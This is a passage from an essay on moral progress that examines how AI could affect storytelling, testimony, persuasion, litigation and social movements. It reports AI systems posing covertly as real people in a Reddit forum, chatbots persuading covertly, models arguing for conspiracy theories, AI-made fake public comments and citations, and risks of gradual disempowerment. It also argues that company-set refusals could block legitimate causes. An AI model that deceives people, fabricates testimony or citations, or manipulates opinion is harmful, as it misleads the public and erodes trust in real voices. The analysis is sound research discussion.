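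Fuerstein prefers to state the standard openly. Following John Dewey, he counts a change as progress if people become more satisfied with their society when they reflect on it, are well informed, and treat one another with sympathy and as equals. Eugenics fails because, under those conditions, it could not have satisfied the people it sterilized. The standard relies on equality and freedom, which he acknowledges are liberal values.

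Jaeggi avoids ranking societies because Europeans long used the idea of progress to call other societies backward and to justify conquering them, and because she wants to allow for many paths of development. Fuerstein accepts that his standard produces rankings, and that Western countries will tend to do well on gender equality. *Trust the Process* replies that a ranking doesn't justify conquest, just as reading better than seven-year-olds doesn't justify adults in using force against them.

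Bina, another philosopher, argues that any theory of moral progress needs a standard of value, though not a picture of a perfect society. He borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Bina's own standard is people's power to act and decide for themselves. By that standard, Virginia's law was wrong because it took a decision away from Carrie Buck, but someone who valued the health of the population more would reject the standard.

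### The realist's answer

A moral realist would say that Carrie Buck had a claim over her own body whether or not anyone in Virginia recognized it. On this view, eugenics was a mistake because it denied a moral fact, much as a doctor makes a mistake by denying that a patient is ill. Realism explains how a whole society can be wrong, and how even a fair process can lead to the wrong result, but not how people can find out what the moral facts are.

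The Catholic Church's opposition to sterilization shows both the appeal of realism and this difficulty. Catholics helped to defeat sterilization bills in Louisiana, and Pierce Butler, the only Catholic on the Supreme Court, was the only justice to dissent in *Buck v. Bell*. In 1930 Pope Pius XI declared that governments have no direct power over the bodies of innocent people. He based this view on a moral law that he believed came from God, not on consulting patients, and he was right about sterilization when most American experts were wrong.

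In the same letter, however, the pope invoked the same authority to condemn contraception and tell wives to obey their husbands. A realist who accepts his view of sterilization but not of marriage needs some way to tell which view is right. Asking the people affected by a rule and checking who benefits from it would be good ways to start. A realist therefore needs some test like Anderson's, and can treat its results as evidence about moral facts.

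### Can a fair process be enough?

A more radical position is that nothing beyond the process is needed. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* explains this with a distinction from John Rawls. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure, because a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Fair gambling has no separate standard for who should have won, so any result is fair if nobody cheats. On the purely procedural view, moral progress is more like fair gambling than a trial.

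This view has advantages. People can use it to decide what to do without first knowing the ultimate moral goals. It might also explain why some movements succeeded, if they came close to following the right procedure. And it fits a scientific picture of the world better than mysterious moral facts do.

Defenders of a procedural account of moral progress still have to explain why the results matter. Abolishing slavery mattered enormously, but a household that fairly decides to alphabetize its books has not made moral progress. Kitcher could say that good conversations help people live together and carry out their own plans, but then morality seems to be only a means of getting what we want. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* suggests looking at things that exist because people jointly maintain them, such as money and marriage. A banknote really is worth something, but only because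 people treat it that way. Perhaps people can create new moral facts together in a similar way, though the paper leaves this question open.

On this view, sterilizing Carrie Buck would have been progress if an ideal conversation had permanently approved it. Kitcher would answer that no conversation among sympathetic equals could have done so. That is plausible, but the verdict then depends on the conditions set for the conversation, and Kitcher derives those from history. He studies clear cases of progress, mainly the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love, and asks what they had in common. A eugenicist in 1927 could have applied the same method to sewers and compulsory vaccination, and he would have concluded that progress happens when experts overrule ignorant opposition. Holmes used a similar argument from vaccination when he upheld Buck's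 sterilization that year.

So the circularity objection refutes the claim that a process can be judged without any values. It is weaker against Anderson's modest test, which needs only the assumptions that everyone affected counts and that what they say about their own lives is evidence. Someone who denied that Carrie Buck counted would reject this test too, but eugenicists rarely said outright that people like her didn't count. Holmes thought it relevant that sterilized people often did not mind, and the campaigners in California collected signs of approval. By their own standards, they should have asked the patients. Doris Buck could not have told them what she thought of her operation, because the Colony had hidden it from her.

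## What could AI do to stories and legal argument?

The American eugenics movement needed actors for its film, clergymen for its sermons and lawyers for its test case. Today one person with a chatbot can draft a script, a sermon and a legal complaint for a good or bad cause in an afternoon.

AI can amplify a mechanism that people still carry out, replace the people, or shut the mechanism down by removing a condition it needs. Suppose a hotel cleaner wants the public to know how guests treat her. If she tells her story in Tagalog and an AI model translates and edits it, AI has amplified her account. If a charity instead asks the model to invent a cleaner and her story, AI has replaced her. If readers then come across so many invented cleaners that they stop believing real ones, AI has shut down one way for cleaners to be heard.

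### How readers rate AI fiction

Studies of AI fiction produce different results partly because they use different readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes experiments in which ordinary readers preferred AI texts to human ones, even Shakespeare's, and others in which critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron well above GPT-4.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of American creative writing programmes and three AI models from 2024 to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models were given only instructions and examples, 28 readers with the same training as the human writers strongly preferred the human passages. But 516 college-educated general readers thought the AI passages were better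 written.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors. Both groups now preferred the AI passages. The trained readers chose them for quality about 58 per cent of the time, and the general readers about 70 per cent. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author.

A 450-word passage can't do what Hunt thinks *Clarissa* did over nearly a million words. These readers were also judging style and quality, and someone could admire a story about a hotel cleaner without becoming more considerate towards cleaners.

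Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, came closer to measuring what Hunt describes by asking 380 readers how absorbed they were in a story. German students wrote half the stories and a 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote the other half. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but were less absorbed in the AI stories, apparently because those contained fewer personal pronouns. Newer models write much better, so the result may no longer hold, but it fits Hunt's view that readers became attached to Pamela by spending hundreds of pages with someone who says "I".

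### What a label does

The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* summarizes 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024. Telling readers that AI had written a piece, or helped to write it, lowered their ratings by 6.2 per cent on average. The researchers presented the AI as more human and described the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the drop.

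*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for the AI label. In the study, 254 Americans read a very short AI-written story under a human name, an AI's name or no name. They gave it 4.72 out of 7 on average under the human name and 4.52 under the AI's. The drop is only about 4 per cent, and the study had too few readers to tell such a small difference from chance, so the two sets of results hardly conflict. Readers did think the human author had spent far longer on the story, guessing about two and a half hours, compared with six minutes for the AI.

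People can rate a story lower without feeling less sympathy, so studies of empathy are separate evidence. In Shen's *Empathy Towards AI vs Human Stories*, 985 people each wrote about a personal experience and then read two similar stories. They felt more empathy for the human-written stories than for the AI-written ones, whether or not they knew which was which. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, viewers of a painting of tsunami survivors felt less awe, and therefore less empathy, if they thought AI had made it.

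The evidence on advice points the other way. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice, and thought it showed more understanding, regardless of how it was labelled. Nearly a third of the participants failed a memory check about the task, so many may not have noticed the label. But the two cases may also differ. People want advice to be useful, and it can be useful whoever wrote it, while someone reading about a tsunami survivor may care whether the survivor is real.

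### More stories, more alike

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that when writers received story ideas from AI, readers considered their stories more creative, but the stories were more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a similar result for essays, in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as one by GPT-4. A review of earlier research in *Narrative Flattening* (2026) suggests that changing models wouldn't help much, since models from different companies reuse the same plot devices. The models' stories also tend to over-explain their themes, whereas Richardson left readers of *Pamela* to work out for themselves what was wrong in the summer-house.

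*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of this research looks at writers who take AI suggestions but stay in charge. This use of AI is closer to amplifying writers than replacing them. The paper itself examines stories that AI mostly writes, with a person taking part at one stage.

Sameness matters because writers can help a society notice goods it has overlooked, and they are less likely to do so if they all notice the same things. Communities that copy each other's experiments in living face the same problem. But similar stories can also be valuable. The women at the 1975 meeting in Ithaca discovered a shared problem because their stories were so alike, and they could draw that conclusion because each woman had lived through hers separately. If a hundred stories are alike because the same model helped write them, the similarity is no evidence of a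 shared problem.

### Testimony

Harriet Beecher Stowe could invent Uncle Tom because readers don't expect a novel's characters to exist. But when Southern critics called her picture of slavery false, she relied on other people's testimony to defend it, publishing a second book in 1853 full of court records, advertisements and letters.

A survivor's account counts because the survivor lived through what it describes. Mary Prince dictated hers to Susanna Strickland, a guest in the house where Prince worked, and the secretary of the Anti-Slavery Society edited it. It was still her testimony, and it still would have been if an AI model had helped with the grammar. But readers wanted proof that the events had happened. When a women's antislavery society asked for evidence, the secretary's wife examined Prince's back and described the scars in a letter that appeared in a later edition.

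One doubtful account can damage others. In 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society published the life story of James Williams, a fugitive who had told it to the poet John Greenleaf Whittier. An Alabama newspaper editor showed that many of the names and places were wrong, and the society withdrew the book. Much later the researcher Hank Trent established that Williams really had escaped from slavery but had changed important details. In his 1845 autobiography, Frederick Douglass named his owners and the places where they had held him, although this made it easier for them to find him.

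Inventing a convincing life story used to take skill and time, which limited the number of false accounts. AI could make it quick and easy. Suppose people publish 100 accounts of mistreatment at work, of which 95 are true. If someone then adds 300 invented ones that nobody can tell from the rest, fewer than one in four of all the accounts will be true. A careful reader would have good reason to trust each survivor less, even though the survivors are as honest as before.

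In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The AI posed as a male rape survivor in some comments and as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter in others. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish the results. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in the comments.

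Honest labels protect real testimony but weaken AI-written stories. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), researchers told some readers that AI had written the stories they had just read about parents' experiences. One said she now saw them "as examples instead of real parent experiences". Others read lightly edited excerpts from real people, and one trusted the stories more after learning that parents had written them.

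If AI made testimony easy to invent, anonymous survivors would suffer most. A survivor who gives her name can appear in person, testify under oath or find a journalist who will vouch for her. Anonymous survivors have fewer ways to prove that they exist, and they are often the people with most to fear from an employer or a government.

### AI against professional persuaders

Direct argument can change minds as well as stories can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations with almost 7,000 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's views on British policies 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something else did.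 The AI models moved them 4.6 points further.

The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come mainly from speed. The models wrote nearly 300 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did.

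The models also raised more money than professional fundraisers. People who had talked to an AI model gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. The fundraisers, from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years, raised donations by less than 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI model nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

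People in these studies had agreed to a conversation with someone who might try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, and the third used only the ordinary chatbot. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

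The result on covert influence is reassuring, at least for people whose chats seldom touch on the subject. The open conversation had a large effect, but a chatbot can't force anyone to have one. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues there is no evidence so far of AI changing minds on a large scale outside experiments. Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), also thinks it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive skill into real influence.

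All these experiments measured views on existing policies or small donations to a famous charity, not the acceptance of a new good. Researchers had already put each issue into words in the statements that participants rated. The findings about what persuades people may not carry over either, because accepting a new good may be more like losing a prejudice than like changing one's mind about a tax. Hackenburg's human persuaders did no better with stories and listening than with facts, whereas in Kalla and Broockman's experiments on prejudice, only the conversations with stories had an effect.

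AI models can also be persuasive when what they argue is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Instructing them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

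Having a model refuse to argue for some positions works well when the company that makes it is right about which ones to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. In 1787 even most abolitionists thought Ottobah Cugoano's demand for an end to slavery went too far. A company that trained its model on respectable opinion that year might well have made it refuse to help him. But Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents, so a model willing to argue Cugoano's case could have been useful to him.

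### Cheaper lawsuits

Going to court has usually required money or a lawyer willing to work for free, as James Somerset's lawyers did. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that poor Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. A model that can explain the law and draft a complaint could therefore help many more people make legal arguments.

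In October 2025, NBC News reported on Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, who had lost her eviction case in front of a jury. She used ChatGPT and another AI program to prepare an appeal and won, which saved her tens of thousands of dollars. Journalists are more likely to hear about people like White than about those who followed a chatbot's advice and lost.

Judges have mostly written about AI when it went wrong. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and it warned lawyers that they could face contempt proceedings. By November 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had listed more than 500 instances worldwide of court papers containing material made up by AI. Many came from people without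 a lawyer, the group that cheap legal help is meant to serve.

Courts have generally applied existing rules to these filings. The federal appeals court in New Orleans considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI, but dropped the idea in 2024 and reminded them that they are already responsible for whatever they file. Invented cases may be a temporary problem, because a program can look up whether a case exists. Checking automatically whether a real case supports the argument is much harder.

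By lowering the cost of legal argument, AI helps both sides of a dispute. A landlord can use it to file a hundred eviction cases, and an employer can use it to answer every complaint with a forty-page reply. If people bring many more claims before the same number of judges, each claim will get less attention unless judges use AI as well.

### Precedent and new theories

In a study reported in 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's ruling fit precedent. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions and precedent did not, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried changing their instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but this didn't work.

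This test used one case and a model that companies have since surpassed. It also tested judging, which is a different job from advocacy. New legal theories often consist almost entirely of old materials, as the winning arguments in Somerset's and Vinson's cases did. A model with access to every reported case could do well at finding a forgotten category that fits a new complaint. A lawyer could ask it for twenty theories and pursue the best one.

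A judge still has to accept the theory, and a strong preference for precedent would make that harder. A model that followed most of the early rulings on sexual harassment would have decided against Paulette Barnes, who won because an appeals court disagreed with them. Even as an adviser, a model that estimated her chances from past cases would probably have discouraged her from suing. Even a lost case can help a cause, so an adviser that screens out unpromising claims could remove an early step toward recognition. Cheaper lawsuits work against this, because more claimants can afford to sue on a small chance of winning.

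In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) expect machines that make moral decisions to preserve outdated rules much as the law does. They cite the legal scholar Simon Deakin's study of "frozen accidents" in English employment law. These are rules from the days of master and servant that survive because later rules depend on them. Judges and legislators already create such accidents without machines, and machines could make them last longer.

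AI could also settle disputes before they reach a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with a human arbitrator to review its decisions. A quick private decision may suit builders who disagree about an invoice, but it sets no precedent for later cases. In 2022 Congress barred employers from forcing workers to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, partly because arbitration had kept those claims out of public view. If AI made private settlement fast and cheap enough, people might choose it freely, and courts would hear fewer of the cases from which new law develops.

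### Could AI name a good that nobody has named?

In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 mathematical results that its models had found. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, described the model's central construction as "a completely new bizarre code" and "some alien craziness" in messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). So a model can find concepts that experts had not thought of.

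But mathematicians could accept the result before they understood it, because the proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody has a program that can check a proposed good in this way. The closest equivalent is to ask the people whose lives a new idea describes and to see what happens when they live by it, though both methods take time and can go wrong.

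An example with invented numbers shows why the missing check matters. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 new goods, of which 10 are real, and a panel of people accepts 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the others. The panel will approve 9 real goods and 99 mistakes. If a second, independent panel with the same skill reviews those, about 8 real goods and 10 mistakes will remain. The second panel helps only if it doesn't share the first one's prejudices. In 1927 a second panel of educated Americans would usually not have caught the mistake of approving eugenics, because most such panels would have approved it too.

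Mathematicians can also use a theorem without liking it or understanding the proof, but a good has to make sense to people before they will demand it or pass laws to protect it. If a model described a good as strange to us as that code was to Moshkovitz, the description might be right, but people could not recognize the good until someone had explained it in terms of a life they could want.

Kenward and Sinclair doubt that people would take moral guidance from a machine with unusually progressive values. People often resent anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground, and they distrust outsiders. In 2021 Kenward and Sinclair also expected machines to be limited to weak methods of persuasion, such as giving sensible reasons. The 2026 experiments count against that prediction, because giving people many reasons worked better than anything the human experts tried. It is still unclear whether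 people would accept reasons for a good they had never heard of.

More modestly, AI might help people notice what they have in common. Farley found a pattern by asking a roomful of students about their jobs. Millions of people now tell chatbots about their work, families and health. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which sorts users' conversations into groups and lets the company's staff read summaries instead of the conversations themselves. A similar system might find thousands of people describing the same problem, which has no name yet.

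The people running such a program would have to know what to search for. A program that searched only for unwanted touching, as Cornell's personnel director did, would have missed Kate Harps's complaint. The company would also know about the pattern before the people affected did, and it might have no reason to tell them. In Ithaca the women learned about the pattern from one another and could act on it together. If Harps had described her boss to a chatbot instead, she might have received kind and sensible advice about her own job and never gone to the meeting.

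Researchers could use sexual harassment to test whether a model can name such a good, but they would need a model trained only on texts from before 1974, because every current model has been trained on writing about it. They could give the model what Farley's students said about their jobs and ask what the stories had in common. Women who had held such jobs would still have to say whether any name it produced fitted.

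## What could AI do to social movements and experiments in living?

Social movements and experiments in living depend on what people do. A chatbot could have drafted the press release for the 1975 meeting in Ithaca, but it could not have replaced the 275 women who came. AI may affect movements and experiments most by changing how many people seem to take part, how much participants risk and how much others need their cooperation.

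### Faking a crowd

Tilly thought that campaigners have to display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested this by showing 269 Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration for fairer treatment of asylum seekers, altered to vary how worthy, united, large and committed the crowd looked. Numbers and unity had the most influence on how important the politicians considered the issue, which side they took and what they said they would do. Worthiness and commitment had narrower effects. The study did not follow the politicians' later votes, but numbers and unity, which influenced them most, are also the easiest of the four to fake online.

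In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. Its staff had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives by 2053. The board receives fewer than ten comments on most items, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, a firm that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform, to deliver the comments. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. Even if those five were typical, anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the comments could have been unauthorized. CiviClick's founder denies using AI in this campaign.

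People faked support long before AI. In 1848 the Chartists, who wanted the vote for working men, brought Parliament a petition they said had 5.7 million signatures. Clerks counted fewer than 2 million, including fake ones such as "Mr Punch", and newspapers ridiculed the campaign, though a great many of the signatures were genuine. In 2017 the American communications regulator received 22 million comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them.

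AI makes such fakes harder to spot because it can word every letter differently. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent some 7,000 American state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The legislators' response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI's emails than for the students'.

If officials respond by distrusting all letters, real supporters lose an easy way to show their support. Planning Magazine reports that the Los Angeles agency is considering a system that checks whether commenters are human. That would protect honest campaigners, but if the check also required a name, it might silence a tenant who is afraid of her landlord.

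Unity may be easy to fake as well. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could join online communities and fabricate a consensus. This is a prediction, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, still describes such swarms as emerging. It expects the nearest threat to combine AI with people who know the local culture. But an experiment gives some reason for concern. Researchers planted a committed minority in an online group, and when it made up a quarter of the group, it changed the name that everyone used for a face. So insincere supporters of an alternative can lead people to abandon a convention, at least when little is at stake.

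Fake pictures can make a movement look less trustworthy, even when its own supporters make them. During protests in Iran in January 2026, the monitoring group NewsGuard found seven AI-made videos of demonstrations, produced by both sides, with about 3.5 million views in total (Chopra, 2026, *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*). Fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, an effect known as the "liar's dividend", a term that Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces to 2018. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* argues that AI-enhanced images did a disservice to women whose real stories needed no embellishment.

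Commitment is the hardest display to fake, because a person has to make the sacrifice. A program can't go to prison or on hunger strike. Movements may therefore come to rely more on marches, strikes and arrests, which exclude many people who would once have signed a petition.

### Finding faces in the crowd

AI can also make protesting more dangerous. Martin Beraja and colleagues compared 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest. Later, weather that usually brings protesters out led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. This is some of the best-measured evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest, though news reports miss many protests and the same governments may have tightened control in other ways.

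Xu Xu, a political scientist, compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. After acquiring them, local governments arrested more activists and spent less on public goods. Xu argues that officials who can identify their enemies can arrest those few instead of having to keep everyone fairly content. If so, surveillance harms people who never protest, because officials have less reason to anticipate their demands.

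Surveillance can also discourage people from taking small risks. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police identified him, apparently with facial recognition, and arrested him at a station a few days later. A court then fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organization, and no longer carried out the court's judgments.

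### The power to stop work

Movements often win because their opponents need something from them. Jamaica's planters needed people to cut cane, shops needed customers to buy sugar, and governments need police officers to obey orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on them. If AI systems do most of the work, that dependence weakens, even if no AI tries to seize power.

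Suppose a strike by cleaners costs a hotel chain £1 million a day, and the owners are willing to lose £5 million before they give in. They can hold out for five days. If machines take over 90 per cent of the cleaning, the same strike costs £100,000 a day and the owners can hold out for fifty days. The cleaners will probably run out of money first.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the future, but some historical studies bear on it. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig studied protest campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns in which industrial workers predominated were more likely than most to bring about democracy, which fits the idea that the power to stop production matters. Oil states, whose governments can fund themselves without most citizens' labour, are a rougher comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth helps autocrats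 survive, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time and found no such effect.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if nobody earned wages, human beings would still own the companies and the machines. AI could then make a small elite extremely powerful, but it is hard to see why the elite would lose power too, unless the AI systems had the wrong goals. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but the hotel cleaners would lose their leverage either way.

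The same critique suggests that people could deal with the problem as it appears, since it would develop slowly. But they would need leverage to make anyone act. In *Also very rough response*, an online exchange about the critique, one of the paper's defenders points out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People who live on payments from a state or a fund would be in the pensioner's position.

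In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička considers the direct effects short-lived, but the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the Swing Riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. That reform led to the Parliament that abolished colonial slavery. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the machine-breakers were.

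The timing would then matter a great deal. Partial automation can strengthen the remaining workers if all the work still depends on them. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts. After three days they won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and their final contract restricted automation.

Not every movement depends on labour. The disabled students at Berkeley had no labour to withhold, and won by organizing, going to the newspapers and taking public office. But they needed newspapers that would print their story and officials who cared about bad publicity.

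### AI for organizers and organizing against AI

Organizers can use AI for inexpensive translation, research and design. *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* mentions that AI-made content helped to mobilize people in Nepal's 2025 uprising, but measurements of such help are scarce. In one of the better studies, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked British participants to write down their opinions on divisive questions and trained a model to draft statements that a whole group could accept. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and their groups became less divided. A movement could use such a tool to settle its demands, but it might also lose useful dissent. Elizabeth Heyrick changed the antislavery campaign by attacking a compromise that its leaders found acceptable.

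AI has also given people something to organize against. In November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. They were mostly defending goods everyone already recognized, so the votes show that local campaigns can still beat rich companies, but not that AI has led people to recognize a new good.

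The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 may be closer to that. After 148 days the studios agreed that AI could not receive credit as a writer and that they could not make writers use it. The writers wanted to protect their pay, but they also wanted a human author's work to be treated as different from a machine's, a good that few people had needed to name before. They won these terms by refusing to work while the studios still needed them.

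### More free time for experiments

Experiments in living have usually been expensive. New Harmony cost Owen most of his fortune, and the Berkeley students needed the state to pay for attendants. If AI made societies much richer and they shared the gains, many more people could afford to try an unusual way of living and recover if it failed. They could also use AI to keep the records that earlier experimenters seldom kept.

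A study by OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, suggests that money and time may not be enough. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week and spent the largest share of the extra time on leisure. They became more interested in starting businesses, but the researchers found little evidence that they started more. Participants knew the money would stop, so the study is weak evidence of what people would do with a lifetime income. It also paid individuals scattered among neighbours who still had to work, whereas founding a kibbutz takes a group of people who are free at the same time.

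### Simulated societies

Perhaps people could test a way of life on simulated people before trying it themselves. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The model matched their answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, although it tended to overestimate their size.

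Simulations do worse at reproducing how much people differ. James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer survey questions as thousands of imaginary Americans. The average answers were close to those in a real survey, but they varied less from person to person. The results also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or repeated the exercise a few months later.

Group behaviour is harder still to simulate. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a version of the naming game that Centola's team had used with people. The models settled on shared names without help, and a committed minority could overturn them. But the size of the minority needed varied greatly between models, so a campaigner who used such a simulation to find out how much support she needed would get an answer that depended mainly on the model she chose.

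All these studies compare simulations with things researchers had already measured in people, and most of those measurements took minutes. An experiment in living may take decades, and it is most useful when it contradicts what people expect. A model trained on what kibbutz founders wrote in 1910 would probably have predicted that mothers would be glad to have their children sleep elsewhere. Simulations could still help find obvious flaws, such as a rota nobody can keep to, but they can't supply the testimony of someone who has lived under the new arrangement.

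### The same advice for everyone

More experiments in living would help less if people copied them from a few templates, because independent experiments are much more likely to turn up an overlooked good. People who ask the same few AI models how to live could copy such templates without knowing it.

Models tend to give similar advice. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river or that it is a weaver. Switching to another company's model would therefore not add much variety. The study measured what models write, though, and people don't always follow advice. Someone who would otherwise have copied her neighbours might also hear about more ways of life from a chatbot than from them.

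### ProgressGym

If AI models pass on today's values to very many people, they could help cause value lock-in, in which a society's present values become very hard to revise. Companies usually train models to match people's current preferences, which would include any moral mistakes people are making. As a technical remedy, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to learn how values change.

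The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English, and divided it by century. They further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on each century's text. The resulting 18 models, two for each of nine centuries, were meant to stand in for the people of the time. The researchers then asked each model thousands of moral questions and summarized its answers as 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gave to fairness or loyalty.

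Next they set three tests for a second model, the AI that learns from these simulated people as the centuries pass. In the first, the AI has to keep up with the people's values, and in the second, it has to anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI learns from the simulated people while they are trained on what it writes. It scores well if the people end up closer to the values that later centuries actually held.

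Qiu and colleagues compared retraining an AI on each century's preferences with projecting the trend in those preferences forward. Suppose support for an idea rises from 20 to 25 and then to 35 per cent over three successive centuries. A straight line through the last two figures gives 45 per cent for the next century, and a curve that assumes the rise will keep speeding up gives 50.

Projection made little difference. With the better of two standard training methods, the AI that only followed scored 31.7 on the prediction test, and the best one that projected scored 31.3. When influence ran both ways, the best projection scored 39.0 and the best follower 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect the values of their periods only to a limited degree. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of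 modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model's training included material about human rights.

A deeper problem is that the scoring treats whatever people came to believe later as progress. An American model that followed the trend from 1900 to 1925 would have recommended more sterilization. *ProgressGym* moves in steps of a century, which would smooth out a mistake that lasted a few decades, but not one that lasted centuries, such as slavery.

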